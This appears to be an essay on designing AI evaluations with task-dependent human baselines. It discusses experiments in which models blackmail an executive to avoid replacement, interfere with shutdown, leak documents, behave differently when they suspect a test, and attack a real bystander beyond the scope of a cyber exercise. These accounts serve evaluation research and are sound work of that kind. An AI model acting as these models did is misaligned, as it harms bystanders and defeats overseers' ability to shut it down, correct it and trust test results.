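The students' dormitory advisers had picked out some of them as especially likely to cooperate or defect, but these predictions were nearly useless. The game's name was a better guide to how students played than their reputations were. Players probably also used the name to guess what their partner would do, and many people are willing to cooperate if they think the other person will.

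A model that cooperates half the time whatever the game is called would look about 17 points more cooperative than the Wall Street players and about 17 points less cooperative than the Community players. The real difference is that people respond to the name and the model doesn't, which an evaluator can find only by testing both under both names.

The list of options can matter as much as the name. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give to another, who has no say. In a version John List published in 2007, about 70% of players gave something. When he also let players take a dollar from the other player, only about a third gave anything, and when they could take up to five dollars, only about a tenth did. Giving nothing is the least generous choice in the original game, but it looks quite decent when players could take money instead.

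An alignment evaluation that offers a model several possible actions has the same problem. If the human baseline comes from a version without the worst option, people may look kinder than they would have on the model's version. Researchers who add an extreme option to make a scenario more dramatic therefore need new human data, even if almost nobody picks that option.

Models respond to framing too, but not always as people do. In a study published in 2024, Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari tested three models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with cover stories such as a meeting between business leaders or a conversation between friends. GPT-3.5's choices depended mainly on the story, GPT-4's depended mainly on the payoffs, and LLaMa-2's were influenced by both. Human data collected under one cover story would therefore have been a poor baseline for GPT-3.5 under another.

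Which of these models behaved best depends on what the model is for. A researcher using a model to stand in for human participants needs one that cooperates more in the Community Game, but a company using a model to negotiate its contracts probably doesn't want the meeting's title to affect the outcome.

### When average conduct is too low a standard

Average human conduct is the right comparison when the claim is about how closely a model resembles people, as when it stands in for human participants. It is also useful where custom largely decides what is appropriate, such as how much sympathy to show in a reply to a colleague who missed a deadline. The baseline should then come from people in the role the model will have, such as colleagues, rather than from strangers voting on a verdict.

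The human baseline can also serve as a minimum. If a company replaces clerks with a model that refuses dishonest instructions less often, the change makes things worse, even if the clerks were far from perfect. In the die-roll experiment, many human agents refused instructions to cheat that most of the models carried out. An employer who knew only that the models followed instructions well would have missed this difference.

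But matching people isn't enough when there is a clear standard that people often fail to meet. Some of the human agents cheated when told to, and a model that cheated equally often would have human-level honesty by a behavioral reference, even though it would still be misreporting the rolls. In a more serious case, such as a model that uses blackmail to avoid being shut down, hardly anyone would want to know how often people would do the same before calling it wrong.

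The human average is also less acceptable for a model used at scale. If 5% of clerks are dishonest, an employer can look for them, let them go and keep the other 95%. A model that lies in 5% of cases may do so for any customer, and would produce 50,000 false reports in a million.

An evaluator can get a better standard by describing the instructions to people and asking whether an agent should follow them, rather than counting how many agents cheat. Their answers give a judgment reference, which may be much stricter than what the same people would do with money at stake. The question needs careful wording, because people who judge whether someone broke a rule can be more lenient than people who only report the facts.

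The human average can also be too low a standard for kindness. The physicians on r/AskDocs wrote empathetic replies less than 5% of the time, and a chatbot that matched them would be cold. The people who answered the advice requests in ELEPHANT validated the asker's feelings 22% of the time, but that doesn't establish how often a model should. A model trained down to that rate would have a sycophancy score of zero, yet it could still tell both sides of a quarrel that they were right.

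## Correct behavior for an agent when its instructions change

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as sending emails or running code, often over many steps with nobody checking each one. When its instructions change, the new framing can change what the agent does without changing what it should do, or the reverse. Measuring a change in its behavior therefore doesn't show whether the correct behavior has changed.

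| | The right behavior stays the same | The right behavior changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's behavior changes | A prompt says that all strategies are acceptable, and Ministral 8B blackmails an executive in 68% of runs instead of 18% | A prompt tells Gemini 2.5 Pro to shut down after its task instead of during it, and it finishes the task first |
| The model's behavior stays the same | Claude Opus 4.7 never blackmails the executive, whatever the prompt permits | Claude Mythos 5 gets information that its target is a real bystander, and it attacks just as often |

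The table sorts models by how they respond to a framing, not by how well they behave, so a model that blackmailed people under every prompt would be in the same cell as Claude Opus 4.7.

### The blackmail experiment

In a 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handles email at a fictional company. From the emails, Alex learned that the company would replace it at 5 p.m. that day and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Alex's system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) told it to serve American interests, but the company was adopting a more global outlook.

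Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs, and GPT-4o did so in 15. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

The high rates aren't estimates of how often these models would blackmail someone in ordinary use, because the researchers kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They also closed off honest alternatives, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable. They acknowledge that putting the affair right next to the shutdown may have suggested to the models that they were meant to use it.

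The rates depended heavily on the framing. Removing the conflict over goals cut GPT-4.1's rate from 80% to about zero, but Claude Opus 4's rate fell only to 86%. Explicitly banning the use of personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%. In a separate scenario, the same model leaked confidential documents in 84% of runs when its assigned goal was individual autonomy and in 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first.

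None of these changes affects whether blackmail is acceptable. The ban made the rule explicit, but an employee wouldn't need to read it to know that threatening to expose a colleague's affair is wrong.

### When the model said the situation was real

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4, in an added notice, to work out whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before it acted. Across 500 runs, it stated that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and blackmailed in 6.5% of those runs. It stated that the situation was real 21.4% of the time and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. In the remaining runs, it didn't say which it was in.

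The model decided for itself in each run whether the scenario was a test or real, and whatever led it to take the emails at face value may also have led it to take the threat of replacement more seriously. The runs therefore don't establish that the model behaves well when it thinks someone is watching, though that may be true. Anthropic adds that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior.

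The result still means that a single blackmail rate can be misleading. Suppose a model blackmails in 6.5% of the runs it considers tests and 55.1% of the runs it considers real. If it suspects a test half the time, its overall rate is about 31%. If a later version suspects a test 95% of the time and is otherwise identical, its overall rate is about 9%. The overall rate has fallen by more than two thirds, but the model is just as likely to blackmail someone when it thinks the situation is real.

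### Twenty-two models and five sets of instructions

A 2026 follow-up ran the scenario on 22 models from nine developers, under up to five conditions. One condition added nothing to the prompt. The other four each added one line: an instruction not to endanger people, a notice that a compliance team would review the model's actions, a notice that no human would review them, or a statement that all strategies were acceptable, including the use of personal information.

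Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 blackmailed in 0% to 1% of runs under every condition. Other models varied widely, even in how much a safety instruction helped:

| Model | Blackmail with nothing added | Blackmail with a safety instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
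| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |

GPT-4.1's blackmail rate was 24 percentage points lower when it was told in the prompt that its actions would be reviewed than when it was told they wouldn't be. The model may have been avoiding detection, or it may have read the notice as a reminder to follow the rules. People also behave better around a compliance team for both of these reasons.

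The near-zero scores are good news, but they have the weakness described above. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in its replies, and by 2026 the scenario was well known. The model also gave ethical reasons for refusing, so suspicion of a test may not fully explain its refusals. A low blackmail score also doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. With nothing added to the prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed the executive, but it leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs.

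Ministral 8B is the clearest case of a framing that explains behavior without justifying it. Its blackmail rate rose from 18% to 68% when it was given permission. Developers can explain the blackmail well by pointing to the prompt, and deleting a few lines would prevent many of the cases. However, the executive didn't write the prompt. The company can permit its agent to spend its money or read its files because it owns them, but it can't waive the executive's right not to be threatened, just as a manager couldn't authorize a human assistant to threaten someone.

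A reasonable test is whether the person giving the instruction is entitled to decide the matter. By this test, the instruction "use a blunt tone" changes the right behavior, but "use the affair" doesn't. Consent from the person affected could also change the right behavior. If the executive had agreed to receive a fake threat as part of a security drill, sending one would be fine.

### What would people do in Alex's place?

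No published study seems to have put people in this scenario. Köbis and colleagues could compare people and models on lying about die rolls because both received the same request, but Alex's situation is much harder to recreate for a person. Being replaced by a software upgrade has no close human equivalent, and no ethics board would let researchers make participants believe they could really blackmail someone.

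Role-play is the obvious substitute, but people's answers would depend largely on the task they were given. People asked to play a cornered character in an office thriller might blackmail the executive quite often, because that makes a better story. People asked what they would do if their own boss were about to fire them would probably say they'd look for another job. The same emails would then produce two different human baselines, and neither would establish whether a deployed agent is allowed to blackmail people.

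A human study could still help interpret the models' results. Researchers could show people the emails and ask what they think the author wants Alex to do next. If nearly everyone said "blackmail him", the models' high blackmail rates would partly measure willingness to follow a heavy hint. The behavior would still be wrong, but the rates would be weaker evidence of how models act without such a hint.

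### Why did models interfere with shutdown?

In the blackmail scenario, the right behavior is the same under every prompt, but in shutdown scenarios it can depend on what the user asked for. Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret models' failures in shutdown scenarios.

Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the shutdown and carried on with the problems. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) describes how Palisade then tried clearer wording. In the mildest version, Palisade asked the model to "please allow yourself to be shut down". In the next, it said that the model must, and in the strongest, it added that this took priority over any other instruction. Clearer instructions reduced the interference, but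 OpenAI's reasoning models still resisted in some runs.

In *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation than a will to survive. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same setting and found that it interfered with shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. The interference stopped when they told the model that complying with shutdown came first, and the same wording stopped it in o3 and o4-mini. The models also complied perfectly when asked to shut down only after finishing, which removed the conflict between the two instructions.

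Readers of the post disagreed about how unclear the original instructions had been. One compared the setting to a math quiz where the teacher says to let anyone who comes for your pen take it, and hiding the pen would be strange. A reply from the research team compared it to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early. Most players would assume the announcement was part of the puzzle, and Gemini often reasoned that way about the shutdown notice.

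Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models wanted to survive. They agreed that the models were mostly trying to finish the task, but they had found that the DeepMind wording didn't eliminate the interference in every model. They also argued that removing a behavior with a prompt doesn't prove the behavior was harmless, since someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost anything. A long search can also turn up a prompt that produces the behavior, so they added that they had found the interference on roughly their second attempt.

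Their later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown. The wording and position of the instruction to allow shutdown both affected the results. Surprisingly, models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

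By the end, the two sides agreed on more than the headlines suggest. Both think the models were mainly trying to complete the task. That would explain why the models did it, but whether they were wrong depends on the prompt. A model told only to solve the problems has at least an arguable excuse when it gets a surprise shutdown notice, but a model told that shutdown takes priority over everything else has none, even if its only motive was to finish the math.

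In this case, a human baseline could measure how unclear the prompt was. Researchers could give people the same quiz and the same notice, then count how many try to keep going. If many people treated the mild version as a puzzle, that would support the escape-room reading of that version. If nearly everyone stopped under the strongest version, ambiguity would be a poor explanation for a model that kept going.

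### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The model had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

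Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. But the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, so the attack was on a bystander. Attacking the maintainer could have been part of the job if the designers had planted them as a target.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. Agents on long tasks work from a running summary of their work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real human and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it what it thought about the attack.

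With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it attacked in every run. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" as well reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs.

This goes beyond the 2025 blackmail result because the researchers controlled the information instead of relying on the model's judgment of what was real. Facts about the target changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions, while an order mostly did change its actions. An evaluator who had only asked the model whether the attack was acceptable would have been reassured.

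The replay had two flaws as a test. The additions were in a summary that otherwise described an attack in progress, so the model had contradictory notes, and a real client would normally set the limits of an exercise in the system prompt or the user's message. Still, a human security tester with the same notes would be expected to stop and ask, since a delay does little harm compared with attacking a stranger.

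The gap between answers and actions also depended on the question. Six of the seven models tested often attacked even though they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and never attacked. Its reasoning more often included the possibility that it was in an alignment test, so its good behavior may not carry over to situations that look less like tests.

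Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 similar scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated. It's hard to know how to count an attack on a person the model correctly believes doesn't exist.

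Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure. One objection is that a harmless act in a simulation may not predict a harmful one outside it, just as an actor who fires a blank on a film set isn't a danger to anyone. But the actor is supposed to check that the gun holds blanks, and an agent should likewise check that it is in a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 was wrong about what it was attacking, and its reasons were poor. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers' projects also contain such files.

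A sensible position is that the facts can change whether an action is acceptable, but the model's belief about them is not enough. The model may attack a target if the client has confirmed that it belongs to the exercise. If the model has only convinced itself that the target belongs, evaluators should score the attack as if the target were real.

### What developers' rules allow

Developers have written their own reference rules for these cases. The rules differ in form, but every developer lets instructions change some behaviors and not others.

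Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document describing how Claude should behave, suggests asking what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position, then adjusting the answer for the ways Claude differs from a human professional. For example, Claude often can't verify who it is talking to, and many copies of it may make the same mistake at once.

This human baseline is a judgment about how an ideal person would act in a particular role, not a measurement of how the average employee acts. Blackmail is not exemplary in any role, but correct behavior often depends on the role. For example, an exemplary tutor holds back the answer to a homework problem, while an exemplary research assistant gives it straight away.

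Under the constitution, a business using Claude can limit its topics or give it a persona with another name, and a user can set up a role-play in which false statements aren't lies, because nobody is asserting them sincerely. But instructions can't unlock serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties, and Claude isn't supposed to undermine people's ability to shut it down. Claude should also behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and be especially careful before concluding that a situation isn't real, a standard by which Mythos 5 did badly in July.

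OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them. No instruction can override the top-level rules. OpenAI's other instructions rank next, followed by those of the developer who built the product and then the user's. Many of the rules below the top level are defaults that a user can change. Honesty toward the user is partly such a default, since a user can ask the model to lie to them in a game. But a user can't permit the model to evade shutdown, because a top-level rule forbids it to pursue goals of its own such as self-preservation. Text in a web page or a tool's output has no authority by default, so Alex should treat an email telling it to leak the blueprints as information, not as an order.

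Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it before using it to guide development from 2027.

A model that blackmailed the executive would fail under all three, but the results for the math quiz are less uniform. Microsoft's rule applies even if the prompt didn't mention shutdown, so the ambiguity that Rajamanoharan and Nanda identified would explain the model's behavior without excusing it. Anthropic's rule supports the same conclusion. The Model Spec's ban on self-preservation is harder to apply, because both sides say the models were trying to finish a task the user had set. An evaluator using the Model Spec would have to argue from its other rules, such as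 those on staying within the limits the user has agreed to.

The choice of rule reference can therefore change a model's score even when the prompt and the behavior are the same. A developer's own rules are also a poor standard for comparing developers, since each company would be writing the test for its own models. To compare developers, an evaluator needs a single rule for every model or a judgment reference from people outside the companies.

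### Can framing excuse any failure?

If correct behavior depends on the task, a developer can answer any bad result by saying that the model interpreted the task differently, treating the emails as fiction, the shutdown notice as a puzzle, or the maintainer as a character. Each of these explanations was plausible for at least some runs, and together they could excuse nearly all the behavior described in this section.

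Designers can prevent this by stating before testing which framings may change the verdict, and why. In the blackmail scenario, perhaps only the executive's consent to a drill could change it. Framings that can't change it include the agent's assigned goal, the threat of replacement, the deadline, permission from the company, the absence of monitoring, and the model's own suspicion that it is in a test. Ministral 8B's 8%, 18% and 68% would then all be failure rates on the same standard, and nobody could later discard the 68% result on the grounds that the prompt had allowed the behavior.

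Some published tests don't define the correct behavior. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) criticizes two scenarios in a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The scenarios tested whether a model would secretly report evidence of illegal activity to the American or Chinese authorities. According to the paper, the study never specified what the model should have done. If a model reports the crime in 40% of runs, one reader will see a whistleblower and another will see an agent deceiving its user, and they can't determine who is right from the rate alone. People also disagree about whistleblowing, so the designers might have had to collect judgments from the public, or pick a rule and defend it.

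Designers won't anticipate everything. Nobody at Palisade seems to have planned for a model that would take the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle, and other researchers discovered that reading only when they went through the transcripts. Such a discovery is a good reason to write a clearer prompt and test the model again. If the interference disappears, the original wording was at least partly responsible for it. If the interference continues, the misreading no longer excuses it. Either way, the original runs should keep the verdict they received under the designers' stated standard.

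## Building an evaluation around task-dependent baselines

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its writing assistant corrects users' mistakes. A user pastes in a page of a travel diary that calls Sydney the capital of Australia and asks what the assistant thinks. The assistant can either point out that the capital is Canberra or leave the mistake unmentioned.

In this invented example, 30% of people correct the mistake when told to be supportive, and 50% do when told to be accurate. The assistant corrects it in 40% of runs. It therefore corrects mistakes more often than people or less often than people, depending on which group the developer recruited. A design that catches this has eight steps:

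1. State the claim.
2. Choose the kind of reference.
3. Write down the goal, role, information, time, tools, audience and response format.
4. Make the task equivalent for people and the model.
5. Check that both understood it.
6. Test both under every framing.
7. Compute a human ceiling for each framing.
8. Report every pairing.

### The claim comes first

The claim that the assistant corrects mistakes less often than people do needs a behavioral reference. The claim that it corrects less than users want needs a judgment reference, perhaps from users who read the draft and say what a good helper would do. If the claim is that the assistant breaks our honesty policy, the reference is the policy itself.

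A developer who collects the human data first will be tempted to make whichever claim the data support. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government website, also starts with the evaluation's purpose and the context of use it should inform. In the example, the developer makes the first claim, about an app for hobby writers.

### Writing down the task

| Part of the task | People | Assistant |
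| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | "Help the writer feel good about the draft" or "Help the writer get the draft right" | The same sentence |
| Role | A helper on a writing site | The same |
| Information | The draft and the writer's request | The same, with no earlier conversation |
| Time | Up to three minutes per draft | A fixed limit on reasoning length |
| Tools | No web search | No web search |
| Audience | Only the writer will read the reply | The same |
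| Response format | Free text, up to 100 words | The same |

The word limit matters because a model that normally writes four times as much as a person has more room to fit in a correction.

The developer should keep the exact wording of the task, not a summary. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes a study of GPT models in which relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. For human participants, the record should also include the recruitment ad, because people who signed up to "check drafts for errors" will probably look for errors even if they are told to be supportive.

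### Making it the same task

Cowley and colleagues suggest listing what a task demands of people, such as memory and focus, and what advantages people bring to it, such as real-world experience. They tried this in a study where people and an image classifier had to recognize a new kind of object after seeing it once. The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes, so nobody could rely on past experience. Blurred reminder pictures reduced the load on memory, and the objects were labeled with letters because names might have given people hints. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have matched the test object to the blurred reminders.

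In the diary example, people and the assistant may make different assumptions about the writer. Lin describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model was told that a product cost $8 instead of $5 and responded as if competitors' prices had changed too. An assistant told to be supportive might likewise respond as if the writer were a child or upset. The developer can prevent this by telling both the people and the assistant that the writer is an adult hobbyist. But each added detail also draws attention, so it is better to add only those that a pilot shows are needed.

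### Did they understand it?

A small pilot can show whether people understand the task. Cowley and colleagues also set aside 10% of their trials for attention checks and questions with obvious answers. To check the assistant, the developer can ask it in a separate conversation what the instruction requires and whether the statement about Sydney is true.

Human participants also need a knowledge check, which can change the conclusion. Suppose only 60% of them know that Canberra is the capital, and the rest never correct the mistake. Among those who know, the correction rate is 30/60, or 50%, with the supportive instruction and 50/60, or 83%, with the accurate one. The assistant knows the answer but corrects the mistake only 40% of the time, so it would now do worse than these participants under both framings.

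The check should test what people know, not whether they noticed the mistake. People told to be accurate probably read more carefully, so removing everyone who missed the mistake would remove part of the effect the developer wants to measure. The rest of the example assumes that only mistakes nearly everyone can recognize remain after the pilot, so the 30% and 50% figures mostly reflect what people chose to do.

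Some drafts should contain no mistake, because an assistant that "corrects" every draft would score very well on a test with only flawed ones. Lin describes a similar problem in a test of whether models recognize social blunders. LLaMA2-70B beat both people and GPT-4 because it nearly always answered that the speaker hadn't known something, and it kept giving that answer when the researchers added stories in which the speaker had known.

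### What crossing the framings adds

A crossed design gives each instruction to a separate group of people and to the assistant. Separate groups are safer because someone just told to be accurate may keep looking for mistakes after getting a new instruction.

The design can also distinguish between two assistants with the same average correction rate. Assistant A corrects 40% of mistakes whatever the instruction. Assistant B corrects 30% when told to be supportive and 50% when told to be accurate, so it also averages 40% if each instruction is run equally often. The table shows how many percentage points each assistant is above or below people.

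| Assistant's instruction | People's instruction | Assistant A | Assistant B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supportive | Supportive | +10 | 0 |
| Supportive | Accurate | −10 | −20 |
| Accurate | Supportive | +10 | +20 |
| Accurate | Accurate | −10 | 0 |

Assistant B matches people under both instructions, while Assistant A doesn't match them under either. The two middle rows are baseline mismatches and should not count toward the verdict. They show how wrong the verdict could be if the developer had data from only one group, much as the mismatch loss does for similarity scores.

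A prompt with neither instruction is a third framing. It needs its own group of people, who would have to decide for themselves what kind of feedback the writer wants.

### How many people?

The developer first needs enough people to detect the 20-point difference between the two human groups. The usual targets are a 5% significance level, which means a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives a general formula. For a yes-or-no result, it becomes

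n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of people per group, p₁ and p₂ are the two correction rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two targets. With rates of 30% and 50%,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04 = 90.2

or 91 people per framing. The approximation in *Statistical primer*, a guide to power calculations, gives about 93.

With 91 people in each group, the sample is large enough to show that the instruction changes what people do, but not to judge the assistant, whose 40% is only 10 points from each group's rate. The 95% interval runs from about 21% to 39% for the supportive group and from 40% to 60% for the accurate group, so the assistant is at the edge of both.

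Putting 40% and 30% into the same formula gives a sample size of 353, and 40% and 50% gives 385. The developer therefore needs about 400 people per framing and, on the assistant's side, about 400 different drafts. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times the sample.

These figures treat each person as one observation. If 40 people each reply to ten drafts, their 400 replies provide less information than one reply each from 400 people, because someone who dislikes correcting others will probably stay quiet on all ten. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) measured a related effect in people who rate content. By one measure, accounting for each rater's habits raised the number of raters needed from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

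### Why more runs can't replace people or drafts

Running the assistant 10,000 times on the Sydney page would cost almost nothing and would measure its correction rate on that page to within about one percentage point. It would not show how often the assistant corrects misdated battles or misspelled names, or make the human figures any less uncertain.

If the developer tests k drafts with m runs each, the variance of the average is roughly

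(variance between drafts) / k + (variance between runs) / (k × m)

More runs per draft reduce only the error from variation between runs on the same draft. Suppose the assistant always corrects the mistake in four out of ten drafts and never does in the other six. Its correction rate is 40% whether it gets each draft once or a thousand times, but another ten drafts could easily give 20% or 60%. The margin of error for drafts in general is about 30 points with ten drafts and 5 points with 400, regardless of the number of runs per draft.

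Lin makes the same point about treating repeated answers from one model as answers from separate participants. This inflates the sample size and makes the confidence interval too narrow.

The right number of drafts also depends on the question. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a model can replace human labelers, recommends at least 100 items, because models that passed with 300 usually passed with about 100. That is a reasonable minimum for a pass-or-fail result, but too few to detect a 10-point gap in this example.

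### A ceiling for each framing

The correction rate doesn't show whether the assistant corrects the same drafts that people do. To measure that, the developer needs at least two people per draft under each framing. If each of the 400 people replies to two flawed drafts, every draft gets two human replies.

Suppose first that people given the same instruction are equally likely to correct every draft. Two people told to be supportive would then make the same choice 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of the time, and two people told to be accurate would do so 50% of the time. The ceilings differ even though neither group is more likely to correct some mistakes than others.

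An assistant that never corrects anything would agree with a supportive person 70% of the time, well above that group's ceiling of 58%. The developer should therefore use a measure that subtracts chance agreement, such as kappa, which would give this assistant a score of zero. If the kappa between people is also close to zero, there is no shared pattern for the assistant to match, and only the overall correction rate is worth comparing.

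### From the numbers to a verdict

The last step is to report all the pairings, with their uncertainty, and then decide how broad a claim they support.

- If the verdict is the same under every framing relevant to the assistant's use, state it generally.
- If it flips, state it conditionally.
- If a rule fixes the answer, use people only to check that the rule is clear and feasible.

An assistant that corrected 15% of mistakes under both instructions would correct fewer than people do in each case, so the developer could say that it corrects hobby writers less often than people do. For Assistant A, the developer has to specify the instruction, because the assistant corrects mistakes more often than people when both are asked to be supportive and less often when both are asked to be accurate.

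Some readers will still want one number. If a share w of real users want accuracy and the rest want support, people would correct 30 + 20w percent of mistakes overall, which equals Assistant A's 40% when w is one half. Assistant A therefore corrects more mistakes on average than people would if most users want support, and fewer if most want accuracy, so the comparison could reverse as the app attracts different users. A developer who publishes the average should also publish w.

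The developer also needs to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. If gaps under 5 points don't matter, "matches people" is justified only when the whole interval around the measured gap falls between −5 and 5. A gap of 3 points with an interval from −4 to 10 doesn't justify that verdict.

For the third case, suppose the draft is a note telling a babysitter to give a child ten times the correct dose of a medicine. The assistant should correct the dose under either instruction. Even if only half of people do, the standard remains 100%, because the other half have made a dangerous mistake.

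People are still useful for testing the rule. The developer could give pharmacists a rule such as "correct any dangerous error" and ask them to apply it to the same notes. If they disagree about a dose slightly too high, the rule is unclear. The pharmacists should also get only the information the assistant gets. If the right dose depends on the child's weight and the note leaves it out, nobody can be sure the dose is wrong, so a fair test would have to accept a question about the weight as a correct reply.

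### What existing guidance covers

The framework from Cowley and colleagues is most useful for the fourth and fifth steps. Its three principles are to allow for differences between human and machine cognition, match the trials, and follow good practice from psychology. Their study shows why more than one condition is worth testing. On easy trials, the classifier's accuracy fell from 92.7% for familiar kinds of object to 54.4% for the new kind, while people scored about 95% on both. But to use the framework, a researcher must already know which task to match, which is the hard part in the diary example.

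Most published work would fail at the third step. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 computational linguistics papers in which people judged long model-written texts. They looked for 20 details that would help someone repeat the study and expected most papers to report 15 or 16. The median paper reported 7, even though they counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it.

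Only about half the papers included the guidelines given to the judges. Without them, a reader can't tell whether "good" meant accurate or pleasant. None of the papers used a power calculation to choose the sample size, and the most common number of judges was three. Three careful people may be enough to decide whether a summary contains a wrong date, but they can't show whether 30% or 50% of people would correct it. Fuller reporting would take little effort, since Mei and colleagues fit most of the essential details of their own study into one paragraph.

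*STREAM (ChemBio)* is stricter about the human baseline. For full credit, a report must explain how participants were motivated and how long they actually took. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison. But the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. It has a criterion for reporting the model's results under alternative conditions but none for reporting people's, so a report could get full credit even if people were tested under only one framing of the task.

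Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used the standard to assess reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria, including giving an example question and stating what results would have changed the conclusion. The audit covers only spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

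One of the audit's cases shows how much the response format can matter. On a virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer, but o3 scored 44% and o1 35% when they had to find all the correct answers. The audit also has a baseline mismatch of its own, which a caption discloses. It compares Gemini's score on the easier version of this test with experts' scores on the harder one, which makes Gemini look better than a matched comparison would.

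Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that evaluators should test how much people achieve with an AI system, because contests between people and AI steer developers toward replacing people. Their proposed first study would compare four ways of solving real software problems: a programmer alone, an AI alone, and a programmer and an AI working together, either at the same time or in turns.

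For the diary app, the developer could count the mistakes left in the final draft. Unlike the correction rate, this would account for whether the writer acts on a correction, which may depend on how tactful it is. The count is a better test of whether the assistant helps, but it doesn't remove the framing problem, because the writers also need a goal. Someone writing for their grandchildren may accept fewer corrections than someone hoping to publish. Kulveit and colleagues don't want to abandon standalone tests, which answer a different question.

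### Is it worth the cost?

The diary study needs 800 people, 400 for each instruction. If each person spends ten minutes on two flawed drafts, one correct draft and the knowledge check, participants will work about 133 hours in total. At the roughly $15 an hour that Cowley and colleagues paid, that costs about $2,000, plus platform fees and pay for someone to score the replies. Experts cost far more. The invented example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 15 specialists each working up to eight hours at $200 an hour, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses.

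The developer can reuse the human data for later models as long as the task stays the same, because the data don't depend on the assistant. Kulveit and colleagues similarly suggest using cheap automated tests for most versions and real participants for systems close to release.

Simulated people would be cheaper still, but they are least reliable at showing how people respond to changes in framing, which this design depends on. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models don't react as people do to small rewordings that change the meaning. Kulveit and colleagues see a role for simulated users in early screening, which seems about right. A simulation could help the developer find confusing instructions before paying anyone, but the 30% and 50% figures should come from real people.

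### There are always more framings

No study can test every framing a critic might propose. People might correct 70% of mistakes for a nervous student, for example, or 10% for their boss. The developer should therefore sample framings from real use.

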